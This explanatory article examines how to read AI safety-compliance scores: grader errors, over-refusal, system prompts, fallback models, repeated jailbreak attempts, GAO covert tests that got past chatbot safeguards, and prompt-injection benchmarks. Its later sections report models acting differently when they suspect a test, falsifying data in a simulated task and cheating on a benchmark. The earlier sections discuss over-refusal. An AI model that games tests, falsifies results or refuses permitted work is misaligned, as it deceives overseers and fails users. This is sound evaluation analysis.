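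The average helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts also rose in the controlled comparison, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 of the prompts about illegal behaviour and broadly agreed with the AI graders. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's policy, so the improvement is less likely to exist only under the company's own definition.

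A pass rate also doesn't measure how harmful the failures are, so two models could both fail 1.5 percent of a test even if one's unsafe responses were far more harmful. In the same research, an AI grader rated responses to 620 prompts related to biological risks. It judged 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

### Refusing everything

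OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter article about the new training, says that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". Such a model would score 100 percent on harmful requests, even under the strictest content check.

For this reason, a score on harmful requests needs an over-refusal rate beside it. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions users ask about sensitive subjects are harmful. The invented model responds safely to 98.5 percent of the harmful questions and declines 0.3 percent of the harmless ones, so it gives one or two harmful responses and declines about 30 harmless questions. A more cautious model that responds safely to 99.5 percent of the harmful questions but declines 10 percent of the harmless ones would give about one fewer harmful response and decline about 960 more harmless questions. That might be a good trade if the harmful questions were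 about nerve agents, but a bad one if they were about shoplifting.

A model can get better at handling harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. The claude.ai system prompt improved how Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests, and its over-refusal rate rose only from zero to 0.34 percent.

The over-refusal rate also depends on how refusal is defined, so a model can have a low rate and still be rather unhelpful. Anthropic counts a harmless prompt as refused if the model "declined to engage". If a model responded to a question about medication with three paragraphs of warnings and no answer, that might not count as a refusal. The response would get 2 out of 4 on the helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues used, because it educates the user about safety without helping with the task.

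A model may refuse a harmless question because it is unsure of the answer. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for hallucination, the invention of false facts. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that the models knew when they were unsure. Such refusals reduce both errors and usefulness, but they should not be counted when measuring how often a model declines harmful requests.

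### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a clear rubric gives the wrong score if the grader misapplies it. Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. The detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The violation rate that a developer observes mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true violation rate × detection rate + (1 − true violation rate) × false-alarm rate

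Solving for the true rate gives

true violation rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The invented model's 98.5 percent corresponds to an observed violation rate of 1.5 percent, which could mean any of the following:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True violation rate | True compliance |
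|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 0% | 100% |

If the grader misses half of all violations and flags no safe responses, the model breaks the policy twice as often as the announcement implies. If the grader catches every violation but flags 1.5 percent of safe responses, the model never breaks the policy.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. OpenAI estimates that ordinary traffic contains roughly 50 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would add about 100 false alarms to those 50.

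Grader errors can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose the invented model's predecessor scored 97.0 percent, and the grader used for both models catches every violation but wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant responses. The observed violation rate halved, from 3.0 to 1.5 percent, but the true rate fell by three-quarters, from about 2.0 to 0.5 percent. If the new model's writing style also changed the grader's error rates, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

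A developer can estimate these rates by having people recheck some of the verdicts, but missed violations are hard to find. If the grader passed 985 of 1,000 responses, and people rechecked 300 of those and found no violations, as many as 1 percent of the passes could still plausibly be violations. That would add about ten to the 15 that the grader flagged.

### How often AI graders are wrong

In the joint exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, the grader scored blunt refusals more favorably than other kinds. OpenAI tested the models on 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reviewing many of the apparent failures by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of this difference came from grading errors.

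In one prompt, a supposed landlord who despised certain groups of tenants asked for something professional to tell them. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and recommended lawful criteria, such as income, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 recommended much the same criteria without explicitly refusing, and the grader failed it. OpenAI found that such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. This correction is more believable because it favoured a competitor. The errors also suggest that a grader tuned to refusals will wrongly fail more responses as developers train their models to give safe completions.

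Graders have even more trouble with disguised requests. Yang and colleagues started with 538 plain requests and disguised them in 21 ways, such as by splitting the text into fragments or asking for a poem whose first letters spelled out the harmful message. They then checked seven graders, all specialised safety classifiers of the kind companies use to screen chatbots, against reference labels for four models' responses. The table gives the graders' results on the disguised requests. The last column, calculated here from the error rates, is the score each grader would give the four models' responses combined. By the reference labels, 79.9 percent of those responses were safe.

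| Grader | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Compliance it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 93% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 85% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 36% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 85% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 84% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 77% |

YuFeng-XGuard comes within three points of the right total partly by luck, because its false alarms roughly cancel out the violations it misses. Overall accuracy is just as misleading, because the most accurate grader, Qwen3Guard, was right 83.6 percent of the time, while a grader that called every response safe would have been right 79.9 percent.

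Qwen3Guard can also label a response as disputed, and the table counts those responses as safe. Counting them as unsafe raises Qwen3Guard's detection rate to 60.2 percent and its false-alarm rate to 14.9 percent, so even this choice can change a score.

The graders were much more accurate on plain requests than on disguised ones. Yang and colleagues compared each grader with the reference labels in seven categories of harm, which gives 49 combinations. On plain requests, the disagreement rate was below 8 percent in 40 of them. On disguised requests, it rose in 45 of the 49, and for every grader except PolyGuard it was between 14 and 24 percent in all seven categories. The worst failures involved hidden messages spelled out by first letters. One version of this method got unsafe responses from the four models 91 percent of the time on average, but no grader caught more than 26.4 percent of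 those responses.

These error rates probably overstate the problem for a large developer, whose grader may be a much more capable model with the full policy in its instructions. The reference labels are also imperfect. Three AI models produced most of them, a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed, and human experts checked only samples. Some of the disagreement between graders and labels is about policy. In one example, a model accurately translated a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers. The reference label is "unsafe" because the translation has no warning, but YuFeng-XGuard passed it, and many people would too.

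Schwinn and colleagues instead used human labels for 6,642 responses from attacks on four models. Measured against those labels, four AI graders performed on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The sample was unusually hard, because it contained only responses that another AI grader had already flagged as harmful and so left out the plain refusals that any grader can recognise. Schwinn and colleagues also counted a response as harmful if it went along with the request, even if the instructions would not work. A grader that looked for practical danger would have a legitimate reason to disagree with them.

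Their findings are most worrying for tests that repeat each attack many times and count it as successful if any attempt works. If a grader wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 as harmful, the chance that it makes at least one such error in 1,000 attempts is 63 percent. One of the attacks they studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

A grader's instructions affect the figure, as does its ability. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used one AI model as the grader throughout but wrote its instructions in 12 ways. Across six models' responses to HarmBench, the choice of instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points, and superficial rewording alone could shift it by 20.1 points. By category, the effect was largest for copyright, at 39.6 points, and absent for harassment. The models' ranking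 was steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, which means that on average fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models changed places. Zhang's results therefore give more reason to doubt an absolute figure like 98.5 percent than to doubt a large difference between two models under the same grader.

The size of the grader can matter too. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared graders of several sizes with GPT-5 on a small Norwegian safety test. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a low severity rating or a pass to 44 percent of the failures that GPT-5 considered serious. Two much larger graders did so about 10 percent of the time, and GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in this way 4 percent of the time. GPT-5 is itself an AI grader, so these figures measure agreement with it rather than accuracy. The paper treats any change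 of grader or rubric as creating a new measuring instrument, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports several measurements of the same update to ChatGPT. Each gives a different impression of how much the model had improved at handling signs of psychosis, mania and similar emergencies.

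| Who or what judged the responses | Older model in the comparison | Reported result | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI graders, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August | 92% compliant, up from 27% | About 90% |
| Mental-health experts, on 677 responses | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses | 39% |
| OpenAI's estimate from recent production traffic | GPT-5 from August | 65% fewer responses short of the desired behaviour | 65% |

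The 90 percent comes from the more precise scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the share of failing responses fell from 72.7 to 7.4 percent.

The automated result and the experts' result don't contradict each other, because they compare the newer model with different older models. GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better or worse than the August version of GPT-5. The experts' figure is also a relative change, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A 39 percent reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50 percent to about 30 percent, or from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

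According to the addendum, this test targets the existing models' weak spots, which probably made the automated improvement look larger. OpenAI's later set of hard conversations for GPT-5.4 also targets existing models' weak spots.

OpenAI's addendum reports the automated result of 92.6 percent as a not_unsafe score, but its public article calls the model 92 percent "compliant with our desired behaviors". Avoiding disallowed content is a lower standard than responding well to someone in distress, and someone who read only the article would probably assume the score reflects the higher standard.

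The figures for self-harm are harder to reconcile. The article puts the August model at 77 percent, but the addendum gives it 87.4 percent on conversations about intent to self-harm and 80.5 percent on requests for instructions. No average of those two scores could be 77 percent, so the article's figure must come from a different test or scoring method.

The clinicians' judgement is valuable because it doesn't depend on an AI grader, but it is also imperfect. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI didn't report how often its AI grader agreed with them on the same responses, which would have helped readers estimate the grader's error rates. Because trained clinicians disagree about roughly one response in four, a score of 98.5 percent on mental health would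 mostly show that the model met one company's definition of a good response.

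## Which system was tested, and when two figures can be compared

A score also depends on whether the developer tested the model alone or with the instructions and filters that surround it in a product.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 twice in September 2026, once on the API (the interface for other companies' software) with no system prompt and once on claude.ai with the site's prompt. The results show how much the setup can matter. Both tests used harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). The table gives the share of harmless responses, with Anthropic's error margins in percentage points.

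| Setting | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 96.34% (± 0.16) |
| Consumer site, with its system prompt | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |

On the API, Opus 5 did better, failing on about 37 of every 1,000 requests while Fable 5.1 failed on 53. On claude.ai the order reversed, with about 15 failures per 1,000 for Opus 5 and 5 for Fable 5.1. The error margins don't overlap in either setting, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Which model is safer on this test therefore depends on where people will use it.

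The system prompt probably helped Fable 5.1 so much because it addressed questions about illegal drugs, where the model had fallen furthest behind Opus 5. In June, Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt for the earlier Fable 5 to tell it to decline requests for doses, timing and drug combinations, even when a user presents them as harm reduction. The prompt still allowed information that could save a life in the moment. If Fable 5.1's prompt kept that instruction, it would have corrected many of the responses that failed Anthropic's strict grading.

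A system prompt doesn't always raise the score. In long conversations about child safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 92 percent of the time on the API but 85 percent of the time on claude.ai, which has its own system prompt. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop. When it tested the next model, Sonnet 5, it observed that the site's prompt sometimes made the model more permissive toward fictional and creative requests.

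### The layers around a model

A chatbot has several layers, and a tester can leave out most of them. The innermost is the model, the numerical weights that training produced. Around it are the reasoning settings, the system prompt and the external safeguards. Some developers also review conversations afterwards and investigate suspicious accounts, which can stop repeat offenders but can't change responses they have already received.

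A product's name may not identify which model and safeguards were tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, as do the versions that replaced them in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test of "Mythos" with its filters off therefore also tests the model inside Fable, but not the Fable product.

Reasoning settings are easy to overlook. Many models can work through a problem in a hidden or summarised chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic calls this thinking. Fable 5.1 always thinks, but API customers can switch thinking off for Opus 5, so Anthropic combines results with it on and off in that model's API score. The score of 96.34 percent could be an average of 97.3 percent with thinking and 95.4 percent without, or the two could be equal. The API row in the table therefore compares Fable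 5.1 with thinking always on to Opus 5 with thinking only sometimes on. Opus 5 always thinks on claude.ai, so some of its improvement there may come from thinking instead of the system prompt.

Scores in one system card can also describe different systems, because the tests may use different safeguards. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without external safeguards, to make sure that the model's own behaviour was good enough. For some conversations with subtle signs of self-harm or violence, it also tested Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Its tests for users under 18 had the protections for teenagers switched on.

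### Which score a reader needs

The claude.ai score is the relevant one for someone who uses the claude.ai app, but it is approximate because Anthropic used a nearly final version of the prompt and left out the production filters. Those filters should make the app safer on harmful requests than the tested model was, but they may also block harmless requests that the model would have answered.

A company building its own product on the API needs the API score, which can differ greatly from the score for the developer's own app. Anthropic found that Fable 5 responded appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm 58 percent of the time on the API (± 14 points) and 96 percent on claude.ai (± 6 points). A charity that chose the model for a support service because of the 96 percent figure would need to add its own protections to get that performance. Anthropic encourages API customers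 to add safeguards comparable to those on claude.ai wherever users may be in distress.

With the June prompt, Fable 5 less often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, and less often offered a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned. The prompt was less effective at stopping the model from agreeing that self-harm works as a way of coping. Anthropic says it may have to address this in training.

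An API customer's own system prompt could also make the model less safe than it was when tested without one. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role play. A company whose prompt tells the model to stay in character as a pirate might well see more harmful responses than the API score implies. Neither of Anthropic's two settings resembles that product, so the company would have to test it separately.

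### When another model answers

External safeguards make counting harder if they pass a request to a different model instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched in June with filters that sent queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This process, called fallback, happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned the filters cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests.

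*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated tests of Fable 5's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered the flagged requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The API refused flagged requests, and testers could either send them to Opus 4.8 or score them as failures.

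A refusal lowers the score in a test of ability but usually counts as a pass in a test of harmful requests. Suppose a developer gives the invented model 1,000 harmful requests, and a filter flags 200 of them. The model responds safely to 788 of the other 800. An older model would respond safely to 190 of the flagged requests, and the invented model, with the filter off, would respond safely to 180. The developer could then report any of four scores:

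| Treatment of the 200 flagged requests | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 788 of 800 | 98.5% |
| Block them and count each block as a pass | 988 of 1,000 | 98.8% |
| Grade the older model's responses | 978 of 1,000 | 97.8% |
| Switch off the filter and grade the invented model's responses | 968 of 1,000 | 96.8% |

The relevant figure is 98.8 percent for a customer whose flagged requests are blocked, and 97.8 percent for an app user whose flagged requests go to the older model. The 96.8 percent figure is the best measure of the model itself. The announced 98.5 percent is the least useful because it covers only the requests the filter didn't catch, which may well be the ones the model handles best.

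Fallback to the older model matters even more for the over-refusal rate. If the filter flags 30 of 1,000 harmless requests and the main model declines three of the rest, the rate is 3.3 percent when flagged requests are blocked and 0.3 percent when the older model answers all 30. The older model's answers may be worse than those users expected.

Anthropic's June system card gives results for Fable 5 with the filters and model switching active, and for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, without those safeguards. Their API scores were 96.94 and 97.09 percent, with overlapping error margins. The filters therefore made little measurable difference to the overall score, perhaps because they focus on a few subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. They could still matter a great deal within those subjects.

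Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing. An over-refusal rate measured on biology questions in June, with the filters on, would have been out of date two months later. Anthropic had warned of this in June, calling its Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot".

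### One model's score in four system cards

Developers usually print older models' scores beside those of a new one, so a reader can follow a model from card to card. These are the harmless response rates that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 in four successive system cards:

| System card | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, claude.ai | Sonnet 5, API | Sonnet 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
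| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | 96.94% | 98.51% | – | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | 96.94% | 99.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Sonnet 5's change of 0.02 points is trivial. Fable 5's score on claude.ai rose by about one point, meaning its failure rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 1.49 to 0.46 percent. The error margins were 0.14 points before and 0.07 after, so the change was not ordinary random variation. Anthropic's only explanation for changes in older models' results is "routine evaluation updates".

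If Anthropic had made the questions easier or the grader more lenient and then retested every model, the other claude.ai scores should have risen too, but those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did not change. It seems more likely that Anthropic retested Fable 5 on claude.ai with a newer system prompt or other changed settings. Fable 5's over-refusal rate there also rose, from 0.49 to 0.59 percent, which a more cautious prompt could explain, though the error margins for the two figures overlap.

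The revision changes how much progress Fable 5.1 seems to represent. The new model had about two-thirds fewer failures on claude.ai than Fable 5 did in its June score, but it was no better than Fable 5's September score, at 99.53 percent against 99.54. To its credit, Anthropic printed the less flattering comparison. But someone who remembered "98.5 percent" from a June announcement and then read "99.5 percent" in a September one would naturally conclude that the new model was safer.

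An unchanged score can mislead too. It may be copied from an earlier card, so it isn't evidence that the test stayed the same. Fable 5's API result is identical in all four cards, including its error margin of 0.21 points. A new run would probably have moved the result by at least a few hundredths of a point, so Anthropic most likely copied the old figure, which is reasonable if the test hasn't changed.

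Anthropic changed part of its safety testing for each of these releases. For the June card, it rewrote its prompts about violence to include fewer requests for persuasive justifications and more about planning, such as choosing weapons and scouting a venue. Those prompts count toward the overall harmless response rate, so the June scores aren't strictly comparable with scores in earlier cards. The later changes mostly affected separate tests of long conversations.

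Anthropic handled one of these changes well. Before it revised its long test conversations about tracking and surveillance for the Sonnet 5 card, it had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US government export-control directive. It did not run either model on the revised conversations, so the chart marks both "n/a" instead of reusing their old scores. Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of a chart on political even-handedness because it had changed the testing software and hadn't rerun the model.

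In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns more explicitly that scores from earlier cards generally should not be compared directly with the new ones unless they also appear in the new table, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. Even the older models in the new table may be later versions than the ones OpenAI launched.

A card can also change after publication, so two people could quote different scores for the same model from the same card. OpenAI released the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of responses to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It also added an appendix that day with Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests.

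### Conditions for comparing two figures

Two safety-compliance percentages are directly comparable if the tests used the same items, rubric, grader and settings, and were run at about the same time. A difference in any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The items must match because a few more easy prompts can raise a score by several points. Using the same prompts also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose the invented model fails 30 of 2,000 prompts and its predecessor failed 60, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the developer had drawn a separate set of 2,000 prompts for each model, the 95 percent margin on that difference would be about 0.9 points either way. If both models answered the same prompts, the margin is

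1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Here n is the number of prompts, b is the number that only the older model failed, and c is the number that only the newer model failed. If the newer model's 30 failures were all among the older model's 60, b is 30 and c is 0, and the margin shrinks to about 0.5 points. The calculation requires each model's result on every prompt, which the two percentages don't provide.

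Two compliance percentages can be compared only if they come from the same rubric and the same grader, because two graders can apply the same written rules differently. A developer that upgrades its grader can keep the comparison fair by regrading the old model's saved responses with the new grader.

Matching the settings is more complicated, because there are two sensible ways to do it. A tester who wants to compare models should give both the same system prompt and reasoning settings. Someone choosing between products should test each one as its developer supplies it, even if the prompts differ. Anthropic's claude.ai results are closer to a product comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each had their own site prompt. Differences in settings may also explain some of the disagreements Reuel and colleagues found between organisations reporting on the same benchmark.

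The test date matters because a developer can change the prompt, the filters or the model without changing the product's name. The date would make no difference if both tests used saved copies of all three, but outsiders can usually test only the current version.

When these conditions don't hold, a reader can use a model that appears in both cards to adjust for the change only if the change affected every model equally. For example, if an old model gained one point between cards, the reader would subtract one point from the new model's score. But Fable 5 gained a point on claude.ai while Sonnet 5 gained nothing, so the size of the adjustment would depend on which of them the reader chose.

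Figures that two companies report for their own models almost never meet the conditions for comparison. On hard conversations about harassment, Fable 5.1's score on claude.ai is 20 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 79.0 percent. But the companies used different prompts, policies and settings, so the gap is no reason to prefer either model.

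## What the figure says about determined attackers and everyday use

Even if the test covered exactly the right product, the invented 98.5 percent is an average over test responses, so it doesn't directly measure how the product handles determined attackers or everyday use. Someone who wants help with a weapon may keep trying long after the first refusal, and most people never send a chatbot anything like the test prompts.

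### One attempt and many

Suppose the invented model breaks its policy on 1.5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least one harmful response in n attempts is

P(at least one break) = 1 − 0.985ⁿ

This comes to 14 percent for 10 attempts, 50 percent for 46 and 78 percent for 100. The attacker needs patience but no skill.

The same 98.5 percent could come from a model that always fails on 1.5 percent of the prompts and never fails on the rest. Repeating a prompt would then change nothing, because one that doesn't get harmful help the first time never will. Most models probably fall in between, since they choose words partly at random and some requests are harder for them to handle safely. In the third column of the table, one request in ten gets harmful help on 15 percent of attempts, and the other nine never do.

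| Attempts at one request | Every attempt has a 1.5% chance | A tenth of requests have a 15% chance | 1.5% of requests always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

The announcement would be identical in all three cases, but the developer could distinguish them by running each prompt several times. With 200 prompts and ten runs of each, a failure rate of 1.5 percent means 30 harmful responses. Those responses will come from about 28 different prompts if every attempt carries the same risk, but from only three if a few prompts always fail.

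The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can change the prompt. Someone who tries 100 different requests like those in the test still has about a 78 percent chance of finding one that works. A safety failure on another subject doesn't help an attacker who wants one particular thing, but rewording the request may turn a prompt that never works into one that always does.

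Longer conversations also raise the risk for people who aren't attacking the chatbot. A chatbot that sends 50 replies to a person in distress has 50 chances to respond badly. If each reply independently had a 1.5 percent chance of breaking the policy, 53 percent of such conversations would contain at least one violation.

The chance of success rarely stays constant in a real attack. It rises if the attacker learns from each refusal, and it may jump if someone else has already published a working method. It can also fall if the developer notices the attempts. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

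External safeguards also reduce an attacker's chance of success. If a filter catches 90 percent of the invented model's harmful responses at random, the failure rate per attempt drops from 1.5 to 0.15 percent, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds drops from 78 to 14 percent. In practice the benefit may be smaller, because wording that disguises a request's purpose may get past both the model and the filter.

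### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A fixed attack test runs the same list of jailbreaks on every model. It is easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but when a model refuses, the test goes to the next jailbreak on the list. An adaptive attacker, often another AI model, changes its approach based on the refusal. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra, without the safeguards it uses in production.

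The fixed test covers biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. Half its prompts came from an attacking model that had produced no training data. If the invented model scored 98.5 percent overall on such a test, it could have scored 98.5 percent on both halves, or 100 percent on the familiar half and 97 percent on the unfamiliar half. The score on the unfamiliar half better indicates how the model would handle a stranger's attack. Even for that half, OpenAI's 95 percent confidence intervals can't account for a new method that none of the attacking models would have produced.

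In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate was therefore about four-fifths lower, but roughly one request in twelve still succeeded.

For the adaptive test, OpenAI reports a worst-case success rate. The attackers get n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If it fails once in 100 attempts, the whole set counts as a failure. The rate can't rise as n grows, and it normally falls.

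If every attempt carried the same independent risk, the invented model's worst-case rate would fall from 98.5 percent at one attempt to 86 percent at ten and 22 percent at 100. It would stay at 98.5 percent if the same few requests always failed and the others never did. The whole curve therefore shows how much an attacker gains by persisting. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

Gray Swan's results for prompt injection show how much the number of attempts matters. For the Astra card, it used a benchmark of 1,810 attacks to test whether prompt injections, which are hidden instructions, could redirect an AI agent toward harmful actions such as stealing data. OpenAI reports that, with Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

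If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those results would imply single-attempt rates of about 0.6 percent for Astra and 2.1 percent for Sol. The real single-attempt rates are probably higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. A developer with a rate of 0.6 percent could truthfully say its model resists 99.4 percent of attacks, even though an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about one time in twelve. Gray Swan's tracker figures for chemical and biological weapons are also single-attempt rates, so they understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

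### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested the products that people use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. All four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two gave such information about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

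Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's testers got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. Most compliance tests only have a grader judge the text, so GAO's check is stronger evidence that the failures mattered.

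These results are consistent with a high compliance percentage. Suppose a tester sends the invented model one prompt every three minutes for 12 hours, or 240 prompts. If each prompt has an independent 1.5 percent chance of getting harmful help, the tester has a 97 percent chance of at least one success and will get 3.6 on average. The model would still comply with its policy on about 98.5 percent of the prompts. A complete plan may need more than one harmful answer, but an attacker can build on each one.

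Four tests are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Even if the four were a random sample of similar efforts, the 95 percent Wilson interval for four successes out of four would run from 51 to 100 percent. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026, not a random sample, and randomly assigned each one to a scenario.

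GAO labels the platforms A to D in its results, so a reader can't use the results to choose the safest one. Naming the platforms would have helped only a little, since two were tested on one scenario and two on the other. The results also describe the products as they were in spring 2026, and the companies have released new models since then.

GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also says that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The tests therefore show that someone who knew common ways around the safeguards could save a good deal of time, but not how many people could do this or how many would have succeeded without AI.

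### When a model suspects a test

A test score can look too reassuring if attackers are persistent, or if the model recognises that it may be in a test (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. In the second case, the score describes behaviour that users may never see.

Suppose the invented model recognises 90 percent of the prompts as a test. It keeps to the policy on 99.5 percent of those prompts and on only 89.5 percent of the rest. Its score is

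0.90 × 99.5 + 0.10 × 89.5 = 98.5 percent

If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, 89.5 percent is probably a better guide to how it would respond to similar prompts from users. The announcement would still report 98.5 percent if the model scored the same whether or not it suspected a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that developers and other overseers may find it harder to track what AI agents are doing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

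AISI was testing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying within the limits of a task. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how much, if at all, this affects its behaviour.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower but measures something more serious. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

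cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a reader can't adjust a score for awareness without knowing both. Knowing that 43 percent of transcripts showed an effect is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't reveal whether the true score should be higher or lower.

Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, discounted a very good result partly because the model often showed awareness of being tested. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, which would make it 99.83 percent honest on this task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and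 50.6 percent at the maximum. Because of those rates and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Telling a model that it is being tested sometimes makes it behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, first without and then with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the research very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

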